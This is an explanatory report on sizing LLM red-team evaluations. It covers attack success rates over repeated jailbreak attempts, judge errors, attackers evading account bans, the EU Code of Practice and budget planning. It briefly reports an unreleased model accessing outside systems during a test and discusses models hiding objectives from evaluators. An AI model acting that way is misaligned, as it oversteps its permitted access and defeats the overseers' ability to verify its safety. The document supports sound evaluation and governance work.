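Only the premise about added attempts is purely mathematical. How hard attackers try and how readers use a figure depend on the people involved and vary from model to model. Whether errors cancel the gap is partly a matter of arithmetic, but it also depends on error rates that have to be measured.

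### What the mathematics covers

If one of the first 100 attempts succeeds, at least one of the first 101 does, so the chance of at least one success can't be lower with 101 attempts than with 100. This is true even if the attempts aren't independent or equally likely to succeed, so it applies both to attackers who learn and to those who run out of ideas. Feng and colleagues call the growth of risk with more attempts an "inexorable law", which is slightly too strong, because the chance doesn't grow if the model always refuses.

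Making fewer attempts makes the estimated success rate less precise but does not lower it on average. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds about once in 100 attempts and about 100 times in 10,000.

The result also holds only if the procedure stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues changed the settings of two attacks on Vicuna, an older open-weight model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 64% of requests with five separate searches and up to 25 answers per request, but on only 16% with one search and up to five answers. The success rate of an attack based on a fixed template rose from 32% with one answer to 66% with five. Five answers to the template succeeded about as often as 25 answers to the rewritten prompts. More effort with a different procedure can even give a lower rate. Amazon's Nova models, for example, failed less often in conversations than on single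 prompts.

In some tests, a separate model picks the most promising of several answers, and the judge scores only that one. An extra attempt can then turn a success into a failure, if the model picks a new harmless answer over an earlier harmful one. The effect is probably small, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that success rates were only modestly lower when a separate model chose the answer than when the judge did.

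### Do attackers try harder than evaluators?

The users of a popular model will almost certainly send more prompts in total than its evaluators did. But a lone attacker may not get more attempts at a single request than the evaluators did, because the provider can ban accounts that misuse the model.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt gets the attacker's account banned with probability d. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

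p / [p + (1 − p) × d].

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding (p) and a 5% chance of getting the account banned (d), an attacker with one account has a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. An evaluator who made 100 attempts without any bans would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the test would overstate what this attacker can do. But an attacker with ten accounts has an 84% chance, which the test would understate. Whether the test overstates or understates the risk therefore depends heavily on how easily attackers can open new accounts.

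*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, but cites reports of real misuse as evidence that monitoring accounts can still work against sophisticated campaigns. It also suggests stricter identity or payment checks to make new accounts harder to get. Neither measure helps with open-weight models, which attackers can run on their own computers.

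*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how developers can include bans in their estimates. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each member of a red team tries to get the model to carry them out. For each person, the developer plots the number of successful requests against the time spent. It then adjusts these curves for safeguards it has assessed separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates them. The resulting estimate covers attackers who face bans, but its accuracy depends on the adjustment and the extrapolation.

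Evaluators can face bans as well. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) excluded closed models from *A Coin Flip for Safety* partly because sending harmful text to be judged often got accounts suspended. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, excluded them because systematic attacks would probably breach the providers' terms of service. An outside researcher who follows the rules may therefore get fewer attempts than an attacker who ignores them.

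A developer testing its own model can switch off filters, use the model's weights, or test a version that was not trained to refuse. Such tests can overstate the risk from the finished product, which may have safeguards like those that lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.6.

But privileged access doesn't make up for a lack of time or variety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. It adds that team composition and the number of attack rounds can significantly change the outcome. Extra attempts are also weak evidence if the attack fails about as often on unsafe models as on safe ones, which is the discrimination problem Kaur describes.

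Attackers can also share what they find. If 1,000 people each make ten attempts and one of them publishes a prompt that works, the next attacker benefits from all 10,000 attempts. In that case, it makes sense to compare the evaluator's effort with everyone's combined effort, even for a single request.

### Misreading a correct number

A correctly labelled ASR@1 isn't wrong. If it is 0.5%, then 10,000 users who each send one request like those in the test will see about 50 failures in total. The figure becomes optimistic when a reader takes it for the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds.

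*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises tests that collect one or three answers per prompt at a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model should vary its answers least. Such tests cover many kinds of harm with little compute, but they can't estimate how often a prompt fails under repeated use. The paper proposes sampling the same prompt many times, within a budget the evaluator sets in advance.

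Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee that a model will answer a prompt the same way every time. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single refusal from a model like Sonnet 4.6 is therefore one of several answers it could have given.

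Misreading can also make a model look worse than it is. Attackers had a 63% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. A reader who mistook this for the single-attempt rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of 13. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

Readers aren't solely at fault in these cases, because even a clearly labeled result doesn't give them the figure they need. They can't work out ASR@1,000 from ASR@1, and the obvious extrapolation from a few attempts per request is too low on average.

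### Judge errors over many attempts

The most serious objection to large tests is that they collect the judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its harmless ones. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 attempts at a request is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

A perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The table adds requests with a real chance of failure and a judge that catches 80% of real failures.

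| True chance per attempt | True rate, 10 attempts | Measured, 10 attempts | True rate, 1,000 attempts | Measured, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.5% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 63% | 83% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 8.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the third row, the small test gives 1.8%, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. False alarms barely narrow that gap. They also raise the large test's result to 83%, so comparing the two tests would overstate the gap. In the first row, false alarms account for the whole increase from 1% to 63%.

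A judge's missed failures matter less as attempts accumulate, because one detection is enough to count the request as a failure. A judge that misses 20% of real failures has only a 0.03% chance of missing five in a row, if its errors are independent. False positives, however, tend to accumulate in large tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six judging methods, reports them separately because they directly inflate the measured jailbreak success rate.

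The 63% figure is based on the assumption that every harmless answer has the same chance of a false alarm, but in practice errors cluster. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges frequently mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models. If the 0.1% average came from one request in 1,000 that the judge always got wrong, the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.1% no matter how many attempts the tester made. Most judges probably fall between these extremes.

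Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with repeated plain requests to Llama 2 gives some direct evidence on how much of the growth is real. After 100 answers per request, the success rate depended on who or what did the judging:

| Way of judging | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model | 50% |
| Manual check | about 42% |

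Even by the manual check, repetition raised the rate from roughly zero to 42%. The check was informal and relied on one author's judgement, and Llama 2 is a small, old model. Still, the result suggests that a good judge's false alarms account for only a small part of the increase.

Schwinn and colleagues got much less reassuring results when they collected human labels for 6,642 answers from attacks on four open-weight models. On a balanced subset, four automated judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Another judge had already flagged all the labelled answers, so the set left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to the kind of answers that determine a success rate, rather than to answers in general.

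In one comparison, an attack that could make up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate. Schwinn and colleagues then multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were really harmful, and this attack fell to last place. That correction may be too large when a request has several flagged answers. If the precision is 20% and the errors are independent, a request with ten flagged answers has an 89% chance of at least one real success, but the correction counts it as 20%.

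Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Using several judges is less reliable, because on some requests their judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

### Are published success rates inflated?

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that published success rates are unstable and too high. In a study from May 2026, they ran four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two automated judges and five random seeds. They compared the usual rule, which counts an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, with a stricter rule that requires the judge to return a harmful verdict ten times out of ten.

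The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. The gap disappeared when the judge ran at a temperature of zero, so it came entirely from the judge's inconsistency. Raising the judge's temperature from zero to one lowered success rates by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, under the stricter rule, was from 86% to 32%.

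This is good evidence that the rates are unstable, although the paper is unclear about the number of prompts. One passage mentions a set of ten, where a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points, but the appendix gives 1,000.

The evidence for inflation is weaker. Requiring ten harmful verdicts can only lower a success rate, just as allowing more attempts can only raise it. A judge that recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 60% of the time. A judge at a temperature of zero can also repeat the same wrong verdict every time. Without human labels, the study can't show whether single verdicts overcounted successes or the stricter rule rejected real ones.

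Published rates may therefore overstate how reliably an attack works while understating how likely someone with more attempts is to succeed at least once.

### Does a success do any harm?

A single harmful answer among thousands may give an attacker little real help, partly because jailbreaking can make a model's answers less accurate. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics and biology, so that they could check the answers the models gave when jailbroken. Across eight attacks and five sets of questions, accuracy fell consistently, by up to 92% in mathematics. If that were true of every model, success rates would greatly overstate the danger.

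More capable models seem to lose much less of their performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice science questions. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable.

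The loss may be larger for longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent and found an average loss of 40%. It is also easier to give a useful answer to a multiple-choice question than to a request for a complete plan.

An attacker who makes thousands of attempts also has to find the useful answer. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that wrongly passes 0.1% of the others leaves about 11 answers, which the attacker can easily read. Telling correct instructions from plausible but wrong ones is much harder, especially for someone without the expertise to write them. A lucky answer is also less useful than a prompt that works every time, because the attacker can't reuse it for another request.

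Some harms don't require the attacker to recognise or understand anything. An abusive message does harm as soon as its target reads it, and an agent does harm as soon as it sends private files to a stranger. For these harms, one success among thousands of attempts can be as serious as the success rate indicates.

### When every model fails

In Feng and colleagues' statistical model, ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows, however safe the AI model looks at first. Suppose every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt on one AI model and a 0.01% chance on another. After 100,000 attempts per request, both have success rates above 99.9%, so ASR@N no longer distinguishes them.

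The two models still differ in how many attempts an attacker needs for an even chance of success, which is 69 for the first and about 6,900 for the second. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several numbers of attempts, which would show this difference. A success rate close to 100% at an enormous N is a reason to look at the rest of the curve rather than go back to ASR@1.

### Stopping early, and who benefits

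Testers often stop working on a request after its first success. If the judge is accurate, this doesn't change ASR@N, because the request already counts as a success. But it can inflate the single-attempt rate, which makes the model look worse. Suppose every attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the tester calculates a rate for each request and then averages them, a request that succeeds on the second attempt counts as 50%, and the average over many requests is about 26% instead of 10%.

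Stopping a whole test while the results look good has the opposite effect. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A developer who ran ten such batches and published only the cleanest would have a 99% chance of reporting no failures.

There is little evidence that developers do anything like this. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) takes up Feffer and colleagues' charge of "security theater" and argues that red teaming suits companies that want to acknowledge concerns and show they are already acting on them. The paper interprets how companies present their work, but it includes no data on their budgets or on when they stop testing. Developers also publish unflattering results, such as Anthropic's attack rates for models without added safeguards. Fixing the number of attempts before the test begins would make the developer's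 motives less important.

### When a cheap test is optimistic

For a single request, the premises about attempts, effort and errors fit into one comparison. Let p_test be the chance that the judge flags an attempt in the test, and p_field the chance that a real attacker's attempt succeeds on the deployed model. If attempts are independent and both chances are small, the cheap test is optimistic when

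N × p_field > n × p_test.

The two probabilities are equal if the judge is accurate and the model, the attack and the safeguards are the same in both settings. The test is then optimistic whenever the attacker makes more attempts than the evaluator did, unless the request never succeeds. A single-attempt test is fair for people who try once.

If the evaluator switches off safeguards, p_test is higher than p_field. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success without safeguards and 0.1% with them. A test with ten attempts has an 18% chance of at least one success. An attacker who gets 50 attempts before a ban has a 4.9% chance, so the test is pessimistic. With 500 attempts, the attacker has a 39% chance, and the same test is optimistic. The attacker's chance equals the test's at about 200 attempts.

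False alarms also raise p_test. With ten attempts in the test, 1,000 in the field and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test overestimates the risk only if the true chance of success per attempt is below about 0.001%. For most requests that an attacker has a realistic chance of getting through, false alarms won't offset the effect of testing with fewer attempts.

Skill can matter more than any of these. An attacker with a much better method than the evaluator's raises p_field, so the test can be optimistic even if the attacker makes fewer attempts than the evaluator did.

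## What laws, standards and company policies require

A developer that sets its own evaluation budget can easily choose one much smaller than an attacker's. A law or standard could prevent this by requiring a minimum amount of effort. European law requires an evaluation but leaves its size largely to the developer.

### What is binding in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These developers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 55 does not specify how many attempts, hours or testers this testing requires.

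Until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, a developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard has to show the European Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI, and its provisions on testing are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*. When the Code came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as voluntary and its safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test such models. An appendix lists what companies that sign the Code will provide for an evaluation.

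| Resource | Commitment | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluation | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| Computing | "Adequate" budgets for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | None |
| Access | "Adequate", including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | None |
| Staff | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk | A PhD or three years' work, as indications |
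| Elicitation | At least as good as that of the relevant misusers | None |

The appendix's only figure for the size of an evaluation is 20 business days, given as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not a strict minimum. That period includes preparation and analysis. If half of it goes to attacks, one tester working eight hours a day has 80 hours, enough for about eleven campaigns of the seven hours that UK experts needed to jailbreak one 2025 model. Even if all eleven were independent and failed, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another would succeed would be 24%. A tester with a script could make millions of attempts in the same 80 hours, so the length of an evaluation is a poor guide to the number of attempts.

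The commitment to adequate engineering support covers finding software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. An evaluator who recorded Claude Fable 5's 117 refusals as a hacking score of 0% without investigating further would not meet this commitment.

### Matching the attacker

The rule on elicitation may be more demanding than any fixed budget. If the relevant attackers can pay for 50 million tokens per task, an evaluator who stops at 2.5 million hasn't matched their budget. Signatories also have to match the tools and scaffolding they expect ordinary users to have.

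The difficulty is deciding which attackers are relevant. Developers write the risk scenarios themselves, and a scenario about a lone amateur justifies a much smaller test than one about a state agency. Signatories must also add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, but the European Commission's text doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

Light-weight benchmarks can also help decide whether a model needs outside evaluation. Signatories don't need outside evaluators if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable earlier model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also allow for measurement error and have no other reason to expect a materially higher risk. AISI found that newer models gain more from large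 token budgets, so two models could score the same on a benchmark run with a small budget and differ on one run with a large budget. The last two conditions help only if someone suspects that the small-budget benchmark has missed something.

After release, signatories have to update their risk report if they have good reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance because users can now give the model more computing power. They also give selected outside evaluators free access and promise not to retaliate against those who follow certain rules. That promise could help researchers who have avoided testing closed models for fear of losing their accounts.

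The public may still not learn how large a test was, even if the regulator receives figures like those in Kaur's reporting template. Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office, which oversees these models, can ask for a detailed description of each evaluation and its results. Signatories have to publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and that summary needs only a high-level description.

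Some companies publish part of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares company reports with the Code's rule on elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Readers can compare a stated count like five with the number of attempts an attacker might make, but the word "adequate" gives them nothing to compare.

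### A standard that fixes the result

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published in July 2026, requires a specific result rather than a set amount of effort. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The standard has no legal force.

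The standard doesn't define "easily discovered" numerically, so an evaluator can't determine from it alone when to stop searching. The accompanying test fixes the number of attacks and the threshold for a universal jailbreak, so another evaluator could repeat it at the same size.

A repeat would also need the same settings. Timm and colleagues ran most models at a high level of reasoning, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. They call this choice conservative because it tests a model near its most robust. It is not conservative for public safety, since an attacker who can choose a lower level may have an easier target. The two models that passed faced a slightly harder test because their first screening used a medium level.

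The standard deliberately covers only attacks that other developers already know how to block. Timm and colleagues plan to add more attacks, including adaptive methods, in later versions.

### What companies commit themselves to

Company policies matter most where the law doesn't specify how much testing to do. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU Code. According to the document, OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still defines its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

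A company can change its own policies at any time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a test.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still writing the framework. A safety case doesn't require a fixed number of red-teaming attempts, but its author has to argue that the testing was sufficient, and a reviewer can dispute that argument.

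In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage from research to release. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against large-scale misuse after release. This staging determines when testing should happen, but a minimum amount of testing would need a separate rule.

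A company can publish how many attempts it made in a test without committing to a number in advance. Anthropic publishes its attempt counts, but the highest count it reported for prompt injection fell from 100 to 15 when it switched to a new benchmark. A commitment to report the attack success rate at 100 attempts (ASR@100) would have prevented that. Anthropic came closer to committing to a level of effort when it set a goal of matching its bug bounty participants, because it stated a standard for the search before meeting it.

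### Claims that more attempts can't support

Even a very high minimum might not be enough to verify some safety claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. They asked what access to a model someone would need to check the safety claims in them, and whether independent evaluators routinely have that access. They call the shortfall in access the audit gap.

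They rated 16 instruments amber, meaning that special access arrangements could at least partly close the gap. These include the EU Code and two guidance documents from NIST, the US standards agency. Their table rates three instruments red because evaluators don't have the necessary access at scale, although their text mentions four red instruments. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, is partly green. Most of its claims concern things that a test can measure, such as robustness to specified inputs. A UN resolution has no rating.

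According to Seth and Sankarapu, California's SB-53 requires developers to describe their assessment of catastrophic risks in a transparency report and to report critical incidents within 15 days, but does not require an outside audit before launch. A developer could therefore comply even if nobody else could verify its risk assessment.

The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. In the table, SB-53 and Article 55 rely on the same kinds of evidence, model outputs and documents, yet SB-53 is rated red and Article 55 amber. The red rating depends partly on reading SB-53 as requiring claims about hidden objectives, but Seth and Sankarapu's own summary of its explicit requirements doesn't include such claims. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the legal text.

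The main argument doesn't depend on the ratings, however. A model that hides an objective during a test can leave the same record as a model with no such objective, and in that case a larger budget adds no evidence.

Larger budgets help if a model's concealment is imperfect, but evaluators don't know in advance how effective the concealment is, so no legal minimum could guarantee that a test would detect it.

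Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supplement such tests with evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of a property. In their proposed pilot, an independent verifier would try to reproduce the developer's results and publish the outcome either way. Minimum scores would be set outside the developer and verifier's contract, so that the two couldn't agree on an easy test.

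The pilot also caps the computing budget, for example at one day on a single H100 chip. Seth and Sankarapu include the cap partly to stop verifiers from searching until they find a failure. A cap makes sense for reproducing a stated result, but in red teaming it would favour the developer, because attackers would face no such limit.

They acknowledge that the methods are immature. Probes and smaller experiments are feasible in secure environments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of tests isn't yet practical on the largest models. They propose that, if the pilot fails, governments ask developers to prove narrower claims.

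### Should there be a fixed minimum?

The best argument for a fixed minimum is that a regulator can check it by counting attempts or working days, whereas a dispute over whether a budget was "adequate" may never end. A minimum set in advance would also stop developers from ending a test as soon as the results look good, and would help outside evaluators who are offered too little time.

A testing requirement would matter most for the least careful developers. Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can switch to another model when one refuses, so careful testing by most companies offers limited protection if one model remains easy to break. Testing makes it harder for a developer to claim ignorance of a model's weaknesses, though it doesn't fix them.

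Gaming is a serious problem for testing rules, especially those that set a minimum number of attempts. If a law required 10,000 attempts, a developer could write ten prompts and send 1,000 near-copies of each. If the copies always succeeded or failed together, a test with no failures would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%, compared with 0.03% for 10,000 independent attempts. A useful rule would also have to cover the variety of requests, the attacks and the judge.

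Even a carefully written numerical threshold can become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's chapter say in an accompanying statement that this threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed but may cover hundreds within a few years. They propose reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. At AISI's earlier estimate that hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, models would be able to complete hacking tasks about 34 times as long after two years.

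Cost is a weaker objection while the rules apply only to the largest developers, which the drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies. Running all 1,000 of FAR.AI's random attacks through its longer test would cost about $43,000 at the prices it calculated for the two strongest models. Staff would cost more, at $128,000 for four people working 20 business days at a hypothetical $200 an hour. These costs could burden small companies if the threshold came to cover hundreds of models. The Code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help, but neither provision pays for the tests.

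A fixed minimum would work better alongside the Code's rule on matching attackers than as a replacement for it. Developers would have to make at least a set number of varied attempts, and more if the relevant attackers could do more. They could then no longer justify a tiny test by assuming a weak attacker.

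## Choosing a budget

Developers told to match the relevant attackers still have to work out how much testing that takes. One way is to work backwards from the decision the test will inform. Suppose a company wants to release a writing assistant that runs on another firm's model. It has to decide whether the model's safeguards are enough or whether to add a filter. All prices, volumes and test results in this example are assumed.

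### From the harm to a tolerated rate

The company has to specify which users it is worried about, because different users require different measurements. Many will ask once, in plain words, for something like a letter that falsely accuses a colleague. A few will use a script and a known attack method, and the company assumes each of them gets 1,000 attempts at a request before losing their account. Now and then an expert will study the model's refusals and adapt to them.

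For the plain requests, the tolerated failure rate follows from the harm. If users send M harmful requests a year, each failure does harm worth C, and the company accepts a total harm of H, the tolerated rate is

p = H / (M × C).

If a company expects 50,000 harmful requests, estimates $200 of harm per failure and accepts $10,000 of total harm, it can tolerate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Dollar values are a crude measure of harm to people, but writing them down lets others dispute them. If a single failure would be unacceptable, the company can instead limit the chance of any failure. Keeping that chance to 1% over 50,000 requests requires a failure rate of about 1 in 5 million.

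For the scripted attacker, the company decides to add the filter if ASR@1,000 is above 25%. It records both limits before the first attempt. Kaur wants developers to go further and publish their harm categories, target rates, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, so nobody can reframe the result.

### A first plan

The unit of effort depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Estimating a failure rate for plain requests requires independent prompts, forecasting how the scripted attacker will do requires repeated attempts at each request, and making a claim about experts requires whole campaigns.

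Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate on plain requests is at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent prompts without a failure. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect raises this to about 5,700. The more exact beta-binomial calculation gives about 4,300, so 5,700 is a conservative estimate.

A plan that allows no failures will also reject many good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000. If the company in the example instead plans about 4,740 independent prompts and allows one failure, it gets the same 95% assurance, and this model passes 92% of the time. If the prompts come in families, the 4,740 must be increased in the same way as before. The company accepts the risk of a false alarm and keeps the smaller test.

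| Part of the test | Size | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 5,700 prompts, one answer each | $0.05 per call | $285 |
| Scripted attack | 200 requests, 50 attempts each | $0.05 per call | $500 |
| Expert campaigns | 10 campaigns of 8 hours | $100 per hour | $8,000 |
| Checking the judge | 500 answers read by a person | $2 per answer | $1,000 |

The total is $9,785, most of which goes to the experts. Halving the number of calls would save less than $400. The plan leaves out the cost of writing the prompts, which could easily exceed the cost of sending them.

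The scripted test could split its 10,000 calls differently between requests and attempts per request, but Feng and colleagues found that the split mattered little in their data. With about 8,000 attempts in total, their mean forecast error was between 2.15 and 2.27 percentage points whether they used 40, 80 or 159 requests. With a tenth as many attempts, it rose only to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. (The paper labels both totals ten times too high.) The models were weakly defended, and a robust one would produce fewer successes to fit.

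Before spending the $500, the company should try 20 requests ten times each, for $10. A dry run this small can't measure much, but it can reveal broken software, requests that aren't really harmful, or a judge that flags refusals as harmful.

### From the pilot to a forecast

Suppose the judge flags 215 of the 10,000 answers in the scripted test. A person reads all 215 and rejects 19, which leaves 196 real successes across 44 of the 200 requests. ASR@50 is therefore 22%.

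The reader has time to check another 285 answers, taken at random from those the judge passed, and finds nothing harmful. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of missed successes, so the remaining 9,785 answers could still include about 100. It would be better to read the answers the judge came closest to flagging, particularly on requests with no recorded success, since one missed success there changes the result for the whole request.

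The company now fits the beta-binomial distribution to the number of successes on each request. Suppose this gives an α of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.02, which is about what a test of this size would produce. The forecast is

ASR@1,000 ≈ 1 − (1 − 0.22) × (50/1,000)^0.10 ≈ 42%.

At the two ends of the 95% interval for α, 0.06 and 0.14, the same formula gives a range of 35% to 49%. To also account for chance in the choice of these 200 requests, the company can draw 200 requests from the original set with replacement, refit, and repeat this many times. This widens the interval to roughly 31% to 52%.

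Even the wider interval assumes that the Beta distribution is right. In Feng and colleagues' tests, forecasts of ASR@1,000 from 50 attempts per request were off by 2.3 points on average.

### Whether to buy more

The whole interval lies above the company's 25% limit, so more attempts would be a waste of money. The company should add the filter and test again.

If the limit had been 40%, the pilot would not have settled the question. The company could then have tested more requests or made more attempts at the original ones.

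| Further purchase | Extra calls | Assumed extra cost | Interval if the estimate stays at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 31% to 52% |
| 600 new requests, 50 attempts each | 30,000 | $1,500 | 37% to 47% |
| 950 more attempts at each old request | 190,000 | $9,500 | 35% to 49% |

New requests narrow the interval more for less money. Even measuring ASR@1,000 directly on the old requests leaves a wide interval, because 200 requests are a small sample of everything an attacker might ask for. But neither option would distinguish 42% from 40%, which would take more than 20 times as many requests as the pilot and cost over $10,000.

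More testing is worth buying if it costs less than the chance that it changes the decision multiplied by the amount the better decision would save. Suppose the 600 new requests cost $1,500 and have a 20% chance of changing the decision, and a better decision would save $5,000. The testing is worth $1,000, so the company should decide without it. If a better decision would save $50,000, the testing would be worth $10,000, and the company should buy it.

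The company can test the Beta assumption for $950 by making more attempts at requests that have already survived 50. Trying new requests would do little to test it. Under the fit, a request that survived 50 attempts has a 25% chance of giving way within the next 950. If the company picked 20 survivors at random and made 950 more attempts at each, about five should give way. If none did, which has a 0.3% chance under the fit, the forecast would be too high, and these might be requests that the attack can't break. If 15 did, the forecast would be far too low.

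This check follows the same reasoning as Kazdan and colleagues' rule of giving attempts to the requests with the fewest successes. But the check selects survivors at random, so it also gives a fair sample of them.

### Why "nothing new" is a poor reason to stop

Testers often stop when further attempts find nothing new. In the pilot, a round is one attempt at each of the 200 requests. Around the 50th round, the attack breaks a new request about once every three or four rounds, so there is a 43% chance that three rounds in a row, or 600 attempts, find nothing new. A tester who stopped there might report that the attack would break no more requests, although it is forecast to break about 40 more by the 1,000th round.

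Extending a test after seeing the result can be just as misleading. Suppose the company plans to pass a model if 3,000 independent plain requests produce no failures, but it sees one. It extends the test to 4,740 requests, sees no more failures, and claims a pass, which would have been valid if it had planned from the start for 4,740 requests with one failure allowed. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 had a 5% chance of passing the original test. The extension raises this to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again. The company can avoid this problem by fixing the test size in advance, or by fixing a rule for extensions in advance and calculating the error rate of the whole procedure.

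### Estimating what the test has not found

Software testers have a better way to measure how much remains undiscovered. In fuzzing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs and feeds them to the software under test to find bugs. A fuzzer can run forever, so its users have to decide when to stop. They use the term "residual risk" for the chance that the next input exposes a new bug.

Their main tool comes from codebreaking. As The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while working on the German navy's Enigma machine. If f₁ is the number of kinds of result that have appeared exactly once in n trials, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is

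f₁ / n.

This is because any of the n trials could have come last. A trial in that position would have been a discovery only if its kind appeared in no other trial. The share of trials for which this holds is f₁/n, which should be close to the chance that one further trial is a discovery.

*STADS* (2018) introduced Böhme's framework, which treats software testing like an ecologist's search for new species. It applies the estimate to campaigns that have found no bugs by counting the parts of the code that each input reaches as the "species". An input that exposes a new bug must also discover a new species, so the chance of discovering a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate this risk to a longer campaign.

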